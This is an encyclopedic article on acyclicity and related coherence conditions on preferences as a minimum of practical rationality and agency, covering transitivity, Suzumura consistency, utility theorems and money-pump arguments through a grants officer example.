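# Minimal coherence of preferences as a criterion of practical rationality and agency

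## Preferences, practical rationality and agency

Minimal coherence of preferences is the condition that a person's strict preferences do not form a cycle. Philosophers and economists discuss it as a possible minimum requirement of practical rationality, the kind of rationality concerned with what to do. Some also treat it as a test of whether a being has preferences at all, or is an agent whose conduct others can judge.

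A grants officer at a charitable foundation can fund one of three programmes: malaria nets (A), cataract surgery (B) or schooling (C). She prefers nets to surgery (A ≻ B), surgery to schooling (B ≻ C) and schooling to nets (C ≻ A), where ≻ stands for strict preference, or ranking one option above another. She can easily choose between any two of the programmes, but she has trouble when all three are on the menu, the set of options open to her in a single choice. No option is then maximal, because for each one she prefers another on the same menu. If she funds nets, for example, she prefers schooling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a cycle like this gives no guidance, since by her own ranking she might as well take any of the three or none.

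She could have formed these cyclic preferences without being confused. Suppose she ranks the programmes by lives saved per dollar (nets, surgery, schooling), by how clearly the people helped can see the result (surgery, schooling, nets) and by how far the benefit spreads to family and neighbours (schooling, nets, surgery). Between any two programmes, she prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two of the three criteria. Each ranking is consistent and the rule seems sensible, but together they produce her cycle. Voting theorists call the same pattern Condorcet's paradox when it arises from three voters instead of three criteria.

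### Preference, desire and choice

A preference compares one thing with another from somebody's point of view, whereas a desire is for one thing considered on its own. There is nothing odd in the officer wanting the nets, the surgery and the schooling. She can also prefer one of two things while wanting neither, as when she has to decide which programme to cut.

An encyclopedia entry also titled *Preferences* equates preferring one state of affairs to another with desiring it more strongly or favouring it. Defining preference by strength of desire makes the officer's reported preferences hard to describe. If her desire for each programme had one fixed strength, the programmes could be ranked by strength, as people can be ranked by height, and preferences that followed this ranking could not form a cycle. So either the strength of her desire for nets varies with what she compares them to,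 or preferring is something other than desiring more strongly, or she does not really have the three preferences that she reports.

An observer can see only what a person chooses. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists have largely not gone that far, though many still infer preferences from choices. Those who take preferences to be states of mind point out that choices also depend on beliefs. If the officer signs for nets because she thinks the surgical team has disbanded, her signature does not show that she prefers nets to surgery. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which lottery prize they win.

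Inferring preferences from choices can remove a cycle of strict preferences. The simplest rule counts X as at least as good as Y if the agent picks X from some menu that also contains Y, and counts the two as equal if this holds in both directions. Suppose the officer compares her proposals in pairs and picks nets over surgery, surgery over schooling, and schooling over nets. She must then choose one of all three, and she picks nets. She has now picked schooling when nets were available and nets when schooling was available, so the rule makes her indifferent between them. Whichever programme she picks from the three, one of her strict preferences becomes a tie, which breaks the cycle. Judging whether she is coherent therefore requires first deciding whether the question is about her choices or her state of mind.

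### Indifference and preferential gaps

A colleague of the officer has spent a week considering nets and surgery and ranks neither above the other. He may be indifferent, which means he ranks them as equally good. Or he may have a preferential gap, which means he has no strict preference between them but doesn't rank them as equally good either.

A small improvement to one option shows the difference between indifference and a gap. Suppose a donor adds one free operation to the surgery proposal, B, making it B+. The colleague prefers B+ to B because it is the same programme with one more person able to see. If he was indifferent between A and B, the extra operation makes him prefer B+ to A. If he has a gap, he may still rank neither B+ nor A above the other, because one more operation among thousands does not help him weigh sight against survival.

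The economist Michael Mandler (2025) has turned this into a test on trades. He calls an agent indifferent between two options when the agent prefers exactly the same things to each of them, and prefers each of them to exactly the same things. Equivalently, replacing one option with the other can never turn a harmless series of trades into one that takes the agent from a better option to a worse one. If there is a gap between the options, the replacement can do this. The colleague might trade B+ for A, since he prefers neither, and then trade A for B for the same reason, which leaves him with B even though he prefers B+.

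The small-improvement test presupposes an agent whose preferences are fairly orderly. Someone might regard two options as equals and still not prefer one of them when it improves, because his preferences are disordered in some other way. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which such reasoning reveals a gap in preferences.

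Whichever state the colleague is in, he can choose nets or surgery without passing over an option he prefers. The officer's preferences form a cycle, so any choice passes over a preferred option. This is why having cyclic preferences is a different problem from being unable to decide.

### Practical rationality and Hume's starting point

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* defines practical reason as the general human capacity for resolving, through reflection, the question of what to do. People can exercise it badly in two ways. They can fail to respond to the reasons they have, as when someone bets his life savings on a horse. Philosophers call this a failure of substantive rationality. Their attitudes can also fail to fit together, whatever their reasons, as when someone intends to shop today, believes she must leave now to do so, and does not intend to leave.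 This is a failure of structural rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) lists cyclical preferences as a likely instance.

The officer's case has the features that usually distinguish structural faults. Each of her three preferences would be unremarkable alone, so the fault lies in their combination. A critic who thinks nets are plainly best and a critic who thinks schooling is plainly best can agree that something has gone wrong, while disagreeing about which preference she should give up. Neither needs to know anything about malaria, or about what she knows of it. The fault would also remain if her preferences were about three holiday resorts instead of three programmes.

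Structural coherence guarantees very little about a person's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for doing so. If he forms the intention, his attitudes cohere, but anyone who thinks that reasons depend on what is valuable will deny that he ought to press the button. Some philosophers do not think structural rationality is separate from responsiveness to reasons. They hold that incoherent attitudes are irrational only because they guarantee that the person is failing to respond to her reasons somewhere. In *Which Reasons?*, by contrast, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue that structural rationality is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

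Much of the motive for seeking a standard of rationality that permits the madman's aims goes back to David Hume, who denied that reason can criticise ends. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that a belief is contrary to reason when it disagrees with what it represents. A passion represents nothing. Anger, like thirst, is just a state a person is in, so there is nothing for it to disagree with. Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on the supposition that something exists when it does not, or when the person chooses means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, he added, the fault lies in the false judgment, not the passion. This led to his notorious claims that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer one's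 own lesser good to one's greater while admitting that it is the lesser.

By this standard, the officer's preferences are not irrational, because none of them rests on a false belief about the three programmes. An extreme Humean has no further criticism to make. A moderate Humean, in the terms of John Broome's 1993 essay *Can a Humean be moderate?*, agrees that no single preference is irrational but holds that nobody can rationally have certain sets of preferences together. The moderate can therefore fault the officer without telling her what to fund. Broome doubted that this position is stable. As Mamou recounts, he argued that even the demand for transitivity (if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C) rules nothing out unless rationality limits preferences in some further way.

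Philosophers dispute whether Hume was even a moderate. Many read him as a sceptic about all practical reason, because on his view intentions and actions, like passions, represent nothing and so cannot be contrary to reason. An example of Broome's shows the problem with this scepticism. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He believes nothing false, yet it is very hard to say that his reason is in good order. His end does not fit his other attitudes, and the officer's failure is of the same general type.

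This helps to explain why coherence looks like the natural minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the idea of coherence requirements on attitudes as apparently common ground between most Humeans, who allow no criticism of individual ends, and Kantians, who think that reason ultimately requires people to obey the moral law. But the minimum is still a norm. If it binds the officer, it does so whether or not she cares about being coherent, and a Humean who rejects all objective standards for ends needs to explain why this one is acceptable.

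### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is a being that acts to bring about what it prefers, guided by what it believes. A moral agent is a being whose conduct others can judge right or wrong and who can be held accountable for it. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. The grants officer is all three. A two-year-old who would sleep under one of her nets is a moral patient, and presumably a simple agent when he reaches for a toy, but nobody holds him accountable as they would her. The distinction between moral agents and moral patients matters because "moral evaluation" could mean judging what a being does or deciding how others should treat it. A being that fell short of moral agency might still be a moral patient.

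Which beings are agents depends partly on what preferences are. Philosophers who regard preferences as states of mind tend to attribute them to humans and perhaps to higher animals, but not to machines, plants or institutions, even when these seem to choose in an orderly way. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays, attribute preferences more widely. Some hold that preferences are whatever plays the right causal role in producing behaviour, in humans, animals or machines, and that they are real to the extent that the best theory of that behaviour has to refer to them.

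### The chain from coherence to moral evaluation

These notions combine into an argument. Coherent preferences are a minimal requirement for practical rationality, and agency requires practical rationality. Only agents can be morally evaluated for their conduct, so a being without coherent preferences cannot be. The converse does not follow, because a being with coherent preferences could still lack something else that agency or moral responsibility requires.

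Research on large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, already uses a narrower, related argument. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that selects military targets. It judges damage to target A morally worse than damage to B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and gives a fitting justification each time. They hold that no weighing of moral values can have produced these judgments, because no ranking from less to more wrong matches them. They treat transitivity as necessary for crediting a model with such weighing, but not sufficient, since a process without moral content could also produce an orderly ranking. Their condition is stronger than the absence of cycles, and it applies to judgments of wrongness, whereas the officer's case concerns preferences. They do not claim that a system that fails the condition is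 not an agent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) applies a similar strategy to language models that carry out tasks, using measures of structural coherence that do not depend on any particular moral theory.

Each step of the longer argument can be challenged. The claim that coherence is the minimum requirement of practical rationality depends on whether a cycle is a fault. The best-known argument that it is, the money pump, describes trades that the officer would accept one by one and that would leave her worse off by her own preferences. The claim also depends on how finely she may describe her options. Nets when the alternative is surgery and nets when the alternative is schooling might count as different options, in which case she has no cycle. The minimum may also be higher than the absence of cycles. If rationality requires a ranking of every pair of options, her colleague's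 failure to rank a pair is as much a fault as her cycle.

The step from rationality to agency depends on an ambiguity in the word "rational", which can describe a being that is able to reason about what to do or one that reasons well. If coherence is a requirement on people who have preferences, the officer can violate it and still be an agent, though one who is reasoning badly. If it is a condition of having preferences at all, she never had the three preferences she reported. How often people's preferences cycle also matters, because a threshold set too high would exclude beings whom everyone counts as agents. Tests on language models are relevant too, but they involve systems whose agency is itself disputed.

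The step from coherent preferences to moral evaluation needs a separate argument. If an officer made her ranking of nets, surgery and schooling coherent, we would still have to explain what makes her answerable for acting on it.

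## The conditions, from the weakest to the strongest

Acyclicity, which rules out cycles of preference, is one of several conditions that economists and logicians place on preferences. A couple of the others are weaker and most are stronger. They are easiest to state using the relation "at least as preferred as", written ≽. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of the standard theory of rational choice under risk, defines the other relations from it: strict preference (A ≻ B) means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, indifference (A ~ B) means that both hold, and a preferential gap means that neither does.

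### Irreflexivity and asymmetry

Irreflexivity means that nobody strictly prefers an option to itself, so X ≻ X is never true. Asymmetry means that if X ≻ Y, then not Y ≻ X, so nobody strictly prefers each of two options to the other. Asymmetry is the stronger condition because it also rules out preferring an option to itself, which is the case where X and Y are the same. If the grants officer ranked nets above surgery and surgery above nets at the same time, she would violate asymmetry but not irreflexivity.

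If strict preference is defined from ≽, though, the officer can't violate either condition. A ≻ B requires B ≽ A to be false, while B ≻ A requires it to be true. So these two conditions are more like part of what "strictly prefers" means than standards a person might fail to meet. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper treats irreflexivity as implied by the meaning of preference. If the officer says "nets" on Monday and "surgery" on Tuesday, we would naturally conclude that she changed her mind.

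### Acyclicity and the maximal option

Acyclicity extends the same idea to chains of any length: if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁. Irreflexivity and asymmetry are its one-step and two-step cases. The officer's preferences (A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A) satisfy asymmetry, since she ranks no pair both ways, but they violate acyclicity. Banning only three-step cycles would not be enough, because longer cycles need not contain one. With a fourth programme D, for example, she could have A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A and no strict preference between A and C or between B and D.

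The main reason to treat acyclicity as a natural minimum is the theorem that every nonempty finite menu has a maximal option exactly when strict preference is acyclic.

Suppose first that the officer's strict preferences are acyclic and that she has a menu of n options. She starts by pointing at any one of them. Whenever she strictly prefers another option on the menu, she points at that one instead. She can never return to an option she has left, because the moves in between would form a cycle, so she has to stop after at most n − 1 moves. The option she stops at is maximal, meaning that she strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it.

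Now suppose that her preferences contain a cycle, X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁, and that a menu consists of exactly those options. For each option, the menu contains another that she prefers, so none is maximal. This completes the proof.

The theorem covers every finite menu, but a cycle need not cause a problem on a particular one. If the officer prefers a clean-water programme to nets, surgery and schooling, she can choose it from the menu of four without passing over anything she prefers. Her cycle among the other three matters only if the water programme becomes unavailable. Which menus arise also matters. Mukherji (1977), in *The Existence of Choice Functions*, distinguishes requiring a best option in every compact set of options, a class that includes every finite menu, from requiring one only in the menus that a consumer's prices and income create. He shows that, under a technical assumption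 about the preferences, none of the standard restrictions is necessary for the second requirement.

*Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border 2012) describes a person whose choices form the same cycle as the officer's, but who only ever chooses between two options at a time. These choices are "rational" in a technical sense common in economics, because a single relation ranks each pick as the best on its menu. So anyone who argues that preferences must be acyclic because a person needs a maximal option has to assume that the person could face all three options at once, or that a rational person should be ready to.

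The menu must also be finite for acyclicity to guarantee a maximal option. Someone who always prefers more money has acyclic preferences, but if she may name any whole number of dollars, no option is maximal.

Requiring a maximal option is a modest demand. Border distinguishes a maximal option from a greatest one, which is at least as preferred as everything on the menu. The officer's colleague, who has a gap between nets and surgery, has two maximal options on that menu and no greatest one. Requiring a greatest option on every finite menu would therefore require completeness, because every pair of options is a menu. It would still not require transitivity, because once a person ranks every pair, her maximal options are her greatest options, and acyclicity is enough to guarantee that she has some.

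### Transitivity of strict preference

Transitivity of strict preference, which economists call quasi-transitivity, requires that if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z. It implies acyclicity, because if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, it yields A ≻ C, and asymmetry then excludes C ≻ A. Acyclicity does not imply it, however. Suppose the officer can compare nets with surgery because both are medical, and surgery with schooling because one charity runs both and publishes its results. She prefers nets to surgery and surgery to schooling, but she does not know how to compare nets with schooling. Her preferences are acyclic but violate transitivity of strict preference.

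They also lead her to choose oddly. When only nets and schooling are available, she may choose either. If surgery becomes available too, she would not choose it, but schooling is no longer maximal because she prefers surgery to it, so only nets remain. This is less clearly a fault than a cycle is, since she can still choose something from each menu without passing over an option she prefers.

### Sugar in coffee

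Indifference can also fail to be transitive. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and likes sweeter coffee. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent between the cups in each pair. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, so she strictly prefers three to one.

She has only one strict preference, so there is no cycle, and when offered all three cups she can take two lumps or three. Transitivity of strict preference also holds, since violating it requires at least two strict preferences. But her preferences violate full transitivity, the condition that X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≽ Z. One lump is at least as preferred as two, and two lumps are at least as preferred as three, but one lump is not at least as preferred as three.

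The same book changes one detail to produce a cycle. Suppose that whenever the drinker can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar for her health. She then prefers one lump to two, two to three and, because of the taste, three to one. Her limited palate is the same in both versions, but her preferences form a cycle only when she uses a second criterion to break ties in taste.

In Border's version of the example, he may be indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar for every n, yet he is certainly not indifferent between one microgram and ten million. Suzumura (2007), in *Coherent Preferences, Existence of an Ordering Extension, and the Rationalizability of Choice*, objects that transitive indifference would require people to discriminate infinitesimal differences. This is a good reason not to include full transitivity in the minimum, at least for beings with limited senses.

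Someone who wants to keep indifference transitive can redescribe the case. The drinker can distinguish one lump from two indirectly, because she can taste the difference between one lump and three but not between two and three. Mandler defines two options as indifferent only if they compare in the same way with every other option. One lump and two lumps fail that test, since she prefers three lumps to one but not to two. On this definition indifference is always transitive, and she has a preference gap between neighbouring cups, not indifference. But "indifferent" then no longer describes how the comparison feels to her.

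### Full transitivity and completeness

Full transitivity implies transitivity of strict preference. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≽ C. If C ≽ A were also true, then A ≽ B would give C ≽ B by transitivity, which contradicts B ≻ C. So A ≻ C.

Full transitivity still permits gaps. The colleague, who prefers B+ to B and ranks A against neither, satisfies it. Completeness rules out these gaps by requiring that X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X for any two options. The other conditions limit how preferences fit together, while completeness requires additional preferences. A person can satisfy it and still have a cycle, as the officer does, so completeness alone is neither stronger nor weaker than acyclicity. Together, completeness and transitivity put all the options in a single order, with ties allowed.

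### What utility numbers mean

When preferences are complete and transitive and the options are countable (someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end), there is a function u that assigns each option a number so that

X ≽ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y).

This is the ordinal utility theorem. To construct u, list the options as X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and give Xₙ the weight 1/2ⁿ. Let u(X) be the sum of the weights of all the options the person ranks strictly below X. This sum is finite because the weights add up to at most 1. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity every option ranked below Y is also ranked below X, so u(X) is at least u(Y). If X ≻ Y, then Y itself is also ranked below X, so u(X) is greater. Completeness ensures that X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X for every pair, so the argument covers all the options.

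The converse of the theorem also holds. Numbers are completely and transitively ordered, so any preferences that match the order of numbers assigned to the options must be complete and transitive too. The officer's cyclic preferences would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy.

With uncountably many options, the theorem can fail. Suppose the officer scores programmes on two continuous scales, health and schooling, and looks at schooling only to break exact ties on health. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but Border shows that no utility function can represent it. Of two programmes with the same health score, the one with more schooling must get a higher number, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different health scores cannot overlap, and each contains a fraction, so every health score would need its own fraction. But there are more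 possible health scores than fractions. Economists therefore add a continuity requirement. Under the definition in notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if each option in one sequence is at least as preferred as its counterpart in another, and both sequences approach a limit, then the first limit must be at least as preferred as the second.

Utility numbers of this kind represent only the order of preferences. If the officer ranked nets first, then surgery, then schooling, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would represent her preferences, and so would 1,000, 2 and −7. Neither set implies that she prefers nets to surgery by more than she prefers surgery to schooling. The numbers also do not measure pleasure or allow a comparison between her and her colleague. Border notes that people can want things that give them no pleasure. He adds that if a brain measurement of "utility" failed to predict his choices, he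 would argue that it measured something other than his preferences.

Having a utility function also doesn't show that someone's preferences are sensible. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. A utility function can represent these preferences by assigning 3 to $2, 2 to $1,001 and 1 to $1.

Acyclic preferences with gaps can also be represented numerically, though in a weaker sense. Lahiri (2002), in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications*, gives the maximal options the highest number, removes them, gives the next number down to the options that are now maximal, and so on. An option is always removed before any option it is strictly preferred to, so X ≻ Y guarantees u(X) > u(Y).

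An option can receive a higher number than another without being preferred to it. For the colleague, nets and B+ are in the top layer and B is in the bottom one, so nets receive a higher number than B although he does not prefer nets to B. Lahiri also proves that a finite set of strict preferences can be extended to a strict ranking of all the options if and only if it is acyclic. So we can also describe a minimally coherent agent as one whose strict preferences all agree with some ranking, whether or not she accepts that ranking.

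### Filling gaps without contradiction

Lahiri's ranking has to respect only the agent's strict preferences, so it may rank one option above another that the agent regards as equally good. A more demanding condition is that a person with gaps in her preferences could fill them all and end up with a complete, transitive ranking that keeps every preference she already has, including ties. This extension has to keep every strict preference strict. Border points out that it would otherwise be trivial, because one could declare all options equally good.

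The mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that a transitive relation always has such an extension. The idea is to fill one gap at a time. Suppose the colleague has a gap between nets and surgery. He can rank nets at least as high as surgery and add whatever follows by transitivity. This could overturn one of his strict preferences only if a chain of his existing preferences already led from surgery to nets. But then, by transitivity, he would already have ranked surgery at least as high as nets, and there would have been no gap. So the addition leaves his strict preferences intact, and he can move on to the next gap. For infinitely many options, the proof that the process can be completed uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice.

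Szpilrajn's theorem does not determine how the colleague should fill the gap. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) derives the corollary that if a transitive relation does not already rank b at least as high as a, some complete and transitive extension ranks a strictly above b. So the colleague could consistently come to prefer either nets to surgery or surgery to nets. But he can't rank surgery above nets and nets above the improved surgery proposal, because he already prefers the improved proposal to the original.

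Transitivity is sufficient but not necessary for an extension. In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura showed that a preference relation has a complete and transitive extension if and only if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference. This condition, now called Suzumura consistency, requires that if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁. Bossert's *Suzumura‐consistent relations* describes the result as an unambiguous dividing line.

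The coffee drinker illustrates why consistency is necessary. If she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, then one lump ≽ two lumps ≽ three lumps, so any transitive extension has to include one lump ≽ three lumps. But the extension also has to keep her strict preference for three lumps over one, and no ranking can do both. If she has gaps between neighbouring cups instead, she can complete her preferences by ranking three lumps above two and two above one. So whether her preferences are consistent depends on whether she has ties or gaps between cups that taste the same.

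Suzumura consistency lies between acyclicity and full transitivity. It neither implies transitivity of strict preference nor follows from it. The coffee drinker with real ties satisfies transitivity of strict preference but violates consistency. The officer who prefers nets to surgery and surgery to schooling, but does not rank nets against schooling, satisfies consistency but violates transitivity of strict preference. For someone who ranks every pair, consistency is equivalent to full transitivity. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z but not X ≽ Z, completeness gives Z ≻ X, and these three preferences form a cycle that consistency forbids.

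Bossert and Suzumura recommend replacing transitivity, which many theorists consider too demanding, particularly for groups, with consistency (*Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, 2009). They later added that there is a unique smallest set of additions that makes inconsistent preferences consistent, but no unique smallest set that makes cyclic preferences acyclic (*Expected utility without full transitivity*, 2014). The officer can break her cycle by turning any one of her three strict preferences into a tie, and acyclicity gives no reason to pick one over another. Consistency requires her to turn all three into ties.

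### From one menu to another

These conditions apply to preferences, but a similar condition applies directly to choices. If an option is choosable from a menu, it must remain choosable when other options are removed. Border calls this Sen's α, after the economist Amartya Sen, and traces it to earlier work by John Nash and Herman Chernoff. An officer who is willing to fund nets when the options are nets, surgery and schooling should still be willing to fund them when schooling is removed.

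Anyone who chooses maximal options satisfies this condition, because if she prefers nothing on the large menu to nets, she prefers nothing to nets on a smaller menu drawn from it. The condition also rules out the officer's cycle, provided that she always chooses something. If she picks nets from all three programmes, she must also be willing to pick nets when only nets and schooling are available, but in that case she picks schooling. Picking surgery or schooling from the three violates the condition with a different pair. This argument against cycles uses only her choices, though it again assumes that she faces the three-option menu.

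Menu consistency (α) does not require a full ranking. A full ranking also requires Sen's β, which says that if two options are both choosable from a menu, then after more options are added, either both are still choosable or neither is. The colleague violates β. He might choose either nets or surgery when those are the only options, but once the improved surgery proposal is added, he would no longer choose plain surgery and could still choose nets. The coffee drinker also violates β, because adding three lumps to a choice between one and two rules out one lump but not two. If a person always chooses something and may face any finite menu, she satisfies both α and β exactly when her choices follow a complete and transitive ranking. Gaps and intransitive ties in her preferences lead to violations of β, and cycles lead to violations of α.

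### Independence and continuity

Expected utility theory extends the demand for coherence to lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A grant to a programme that may fail is one example. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, and the other two concern mixtures of lotteries. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

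Independence requires that mixing each of two options with a third, in the same proportion, never changes the preference between them. That is, X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Continuity requires that no outcome be infinitely better or worse than another. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, the person must be indifferent between Y and the mixture pX + (1 − p)Z for some probability p.

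The resulting utilities carry more information than ordinal ones. Suppose the officer ranks nets first and schooling last, and gives them utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between surgery for certain and an 80% chance of nets with a 20% chance of schooling, the utility of surgery is 0.8. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the zero and the unit on a temperature scale, but surgery lies four-fifths of the way from schooling to nets on any such scale. This position describes her preferences about risk and does not measure how much good each programme does.

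She needs far less than this to choose. A very cautious officer might rank lotteries only by their worst possible outcome. She may be too cautious, but her preferences are complete and transitive, so every finite menu has a greatest option for her. Suppose she prefers nets to surgery and surgery to schooling. If nets and surgery each come with an even chance of ending up with schooling instead, she is indifferent between them, which violates independence. She also violates continuity, because any chance of schooling, however small, makes a lottery worse for her than surgery for certain. Even *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends the whole theory, supports continuity only with an argument that is almost a money pump.

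In their 2014 paper, Bossert and Suzumura showed that part of expected utility theory survives when Suzumura consistency replaces transitivity and completeness is not assumed. They kept a form of independence, and also assumed that every lottery is as good as some mixture of a fixed good outcome and a fixed bad one, and that a mixture with a higher chance of the good outcome is better. If an agent satisfies these axioms, any lottery she strictly prefers to another has the higher expected utility, though she may leave many pairs unranked. She can therefore leave lotteries unranked in cases such as the Allais paradox, where many people's choices conflict with every expected-utility ranking.

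### Which condition is the minimum?

The last column of the table names weaker conditions that allow the forbidden pattern.

| Condition | In symbols | A pattern it forbids | Allowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreflexivity | never X ≻ X | A ≻ A | – |
| Asymmetry | if X ≻ Y, not Y ≻ X | A ≻ B, B ≻ A | irreflexivity |
| Acyclicity | if X₁ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, not Xₙ ≻ X₁ | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | asymmetry |
| Transitivity of strict preference | if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, gap between A and C | acyclicity, Suzumura consistency |
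| Suzumura consistency | if X₁ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, not Xₙ ≻ X₁ | A ~ B, B ~ C, C ≻ A | acyclicity, transitivity of strict preference |
| Full transitivity | if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | A ~ B, B ~ C, gap between A and C | transitivity of strict preference, Suzumura consistency |
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | A ≻ B, gaps between C and both | full transitivity |
| Menu consistency (α) | if X is choosable from a menu, then also from any smaller menu containing X | choosing A from {A, B, C} but only B from {A, B} | not comparable: applies to choices |
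| Independence | X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z | ranking lotteries by their worst outcome | completeness with full transitivity |
| Continuity | if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then Y ~ pX + (1 − p)Z for some p | ranking lotteries by their worst outcome | completeness with full transitivity |

Authors disagree about which condition in this table is the minimum. The maximal-option theorem supports stopping at acyclicity, since nothing weaker guarantees that a person can choose from any finite menu without passing over something she prefers. Border thinks any sensible notion of strict preference must be transitive as well as asymmetric, although he allows that indifference may not be transitive. Piper also requires transitivity, arguing that a conscious chooser can apply the idea of ranking one thing above another across several comparisons, and can remember earlier comparisons while making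 later ones. Bossert and Suzumura favour consistency, partly because it is exactly what protects an agent from a money pump if she will accept any trade that leaves her at least as well off. *Money-Pump Arguments* also treats completeness, the ranking of every pair of options, as a requirement of rationality, though von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about it.

Some of this disagreement comes from the cases each author has in mind. Piper treats transitivity as logically equivalent to acyclicity, which is correct for a person who strictly ranks every pair of options. If she prefers nets to surgery and surgery to schooling, acyclicity rules out a preference for schooling over nets, so she must prefer nets to schooling. The two conditions differ only when she ranks some options equally or has no ranking between them.

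Writers also expect different things of a minimal condition. Bossert and Suzumura begin from the economist Lionel Robbins's view that behaviour can be purposive without being completely consistent, and they treat rationality as a matter of degree. Acyclicity is enough for an officer who needs only to make a grant from whatever menu she faces. A case for a stronger condition has to show what is wrong with preferences that always leave her a maximal option to choose. For example, her willingness to fund schooling might depend on whether surgery is also on the menu, even though she would never fund surgery.

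## The money-pump argument against cyclical preferences

The officer's cyclical preferences leave her with no maximal option when nets, surgery and schooling are all available, but she might never have to choose among all three. The money-pump argument requires only a series of choices between two options at a time.

Suppose this year's grant is going to nets (A). A broker will redirect it for £1 a time, and the officer would rather keep her money, other things being equal. She prefers schooling (C) to nets, so she pays £1 to move the grant to schooling. She prefers surgery (B) to schooling, so she pays another £1 to move it to surgery. She prefers nets to surgery, so she pays a third £1 to move it back. The grant is now where it started, she is £3 poorer, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

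Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. In their version, a Mr S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the extra prestige of each higher rank is worth $500 to him. But $1,000 is too much to give up, so he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. His head of department collects a bribe each time he switches to a post he prefers.

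The officer loses her £3 only if all of the following hold:

- Each preference survives the payment. She must prefer schooling less £1 to nets, surgery less £2 to schooling less £1, and nets less £3 to surgery less £2.
- She acts on each preference when the offer comes, without considering later offers.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
- She would rather have the £3 than not.

To conclude from her loss that she is irrational, the argument also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.

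Gustafsson defends the first assumption by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so some loss must be too small to reverse the preference. The loss doesn't have to be money. If the officer cared only about things that come in whole units, such as operations, the broker could ask her to accept a small risk of losing one. Some philosophers object to the third assumption because people can revise their preferences. That is true, but if the officer has to give up her cyclical preferences to escape the broker, the argument against them has succeeded.

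The second assumption is the weakest, because an officer who knew what was coming would have good reason to think about it. If she didn't know, her loss would prove little about her rationality, because a broker can take money even from perfectly rational customers if he knows more than they do.

### Looking ahead

Suppose the officer knows that the broker will make the three offers in order and will leave if she refuses one. She can then use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last choice and using that prediction at the earlier ones. At the third offer she would hold surgery and pay to return to nets. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with nets less £3, while refusing it would leave her with schooling less £1. She prefers the latter, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her schooling for £1, which she prefers to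 keeping nets. The basic pump fails because she makes only the first trade and ends up with a programme she prefers to the one she started with.

Wlodek Rabinowicz blocked this escape in 2000 with a broker who comes back after a refusal. In the version that Arif Ahmed gives in *Rational choice*, the same offer is open on three mornings. If the officer makes no trades, she keeps nets. One trade gets her schooling less £1, two get her surgery less £2, and three get her nets less £3. She prefers each result to the one before, so on the last morning she will trade no matter what she holds. On the second morning, trading means making one more trade in total than she otherwise would, so she trades then too, and the same reasoning applies to the first morning. She ends up with nets again and £3 poorer, even though she could foresee this from the start.

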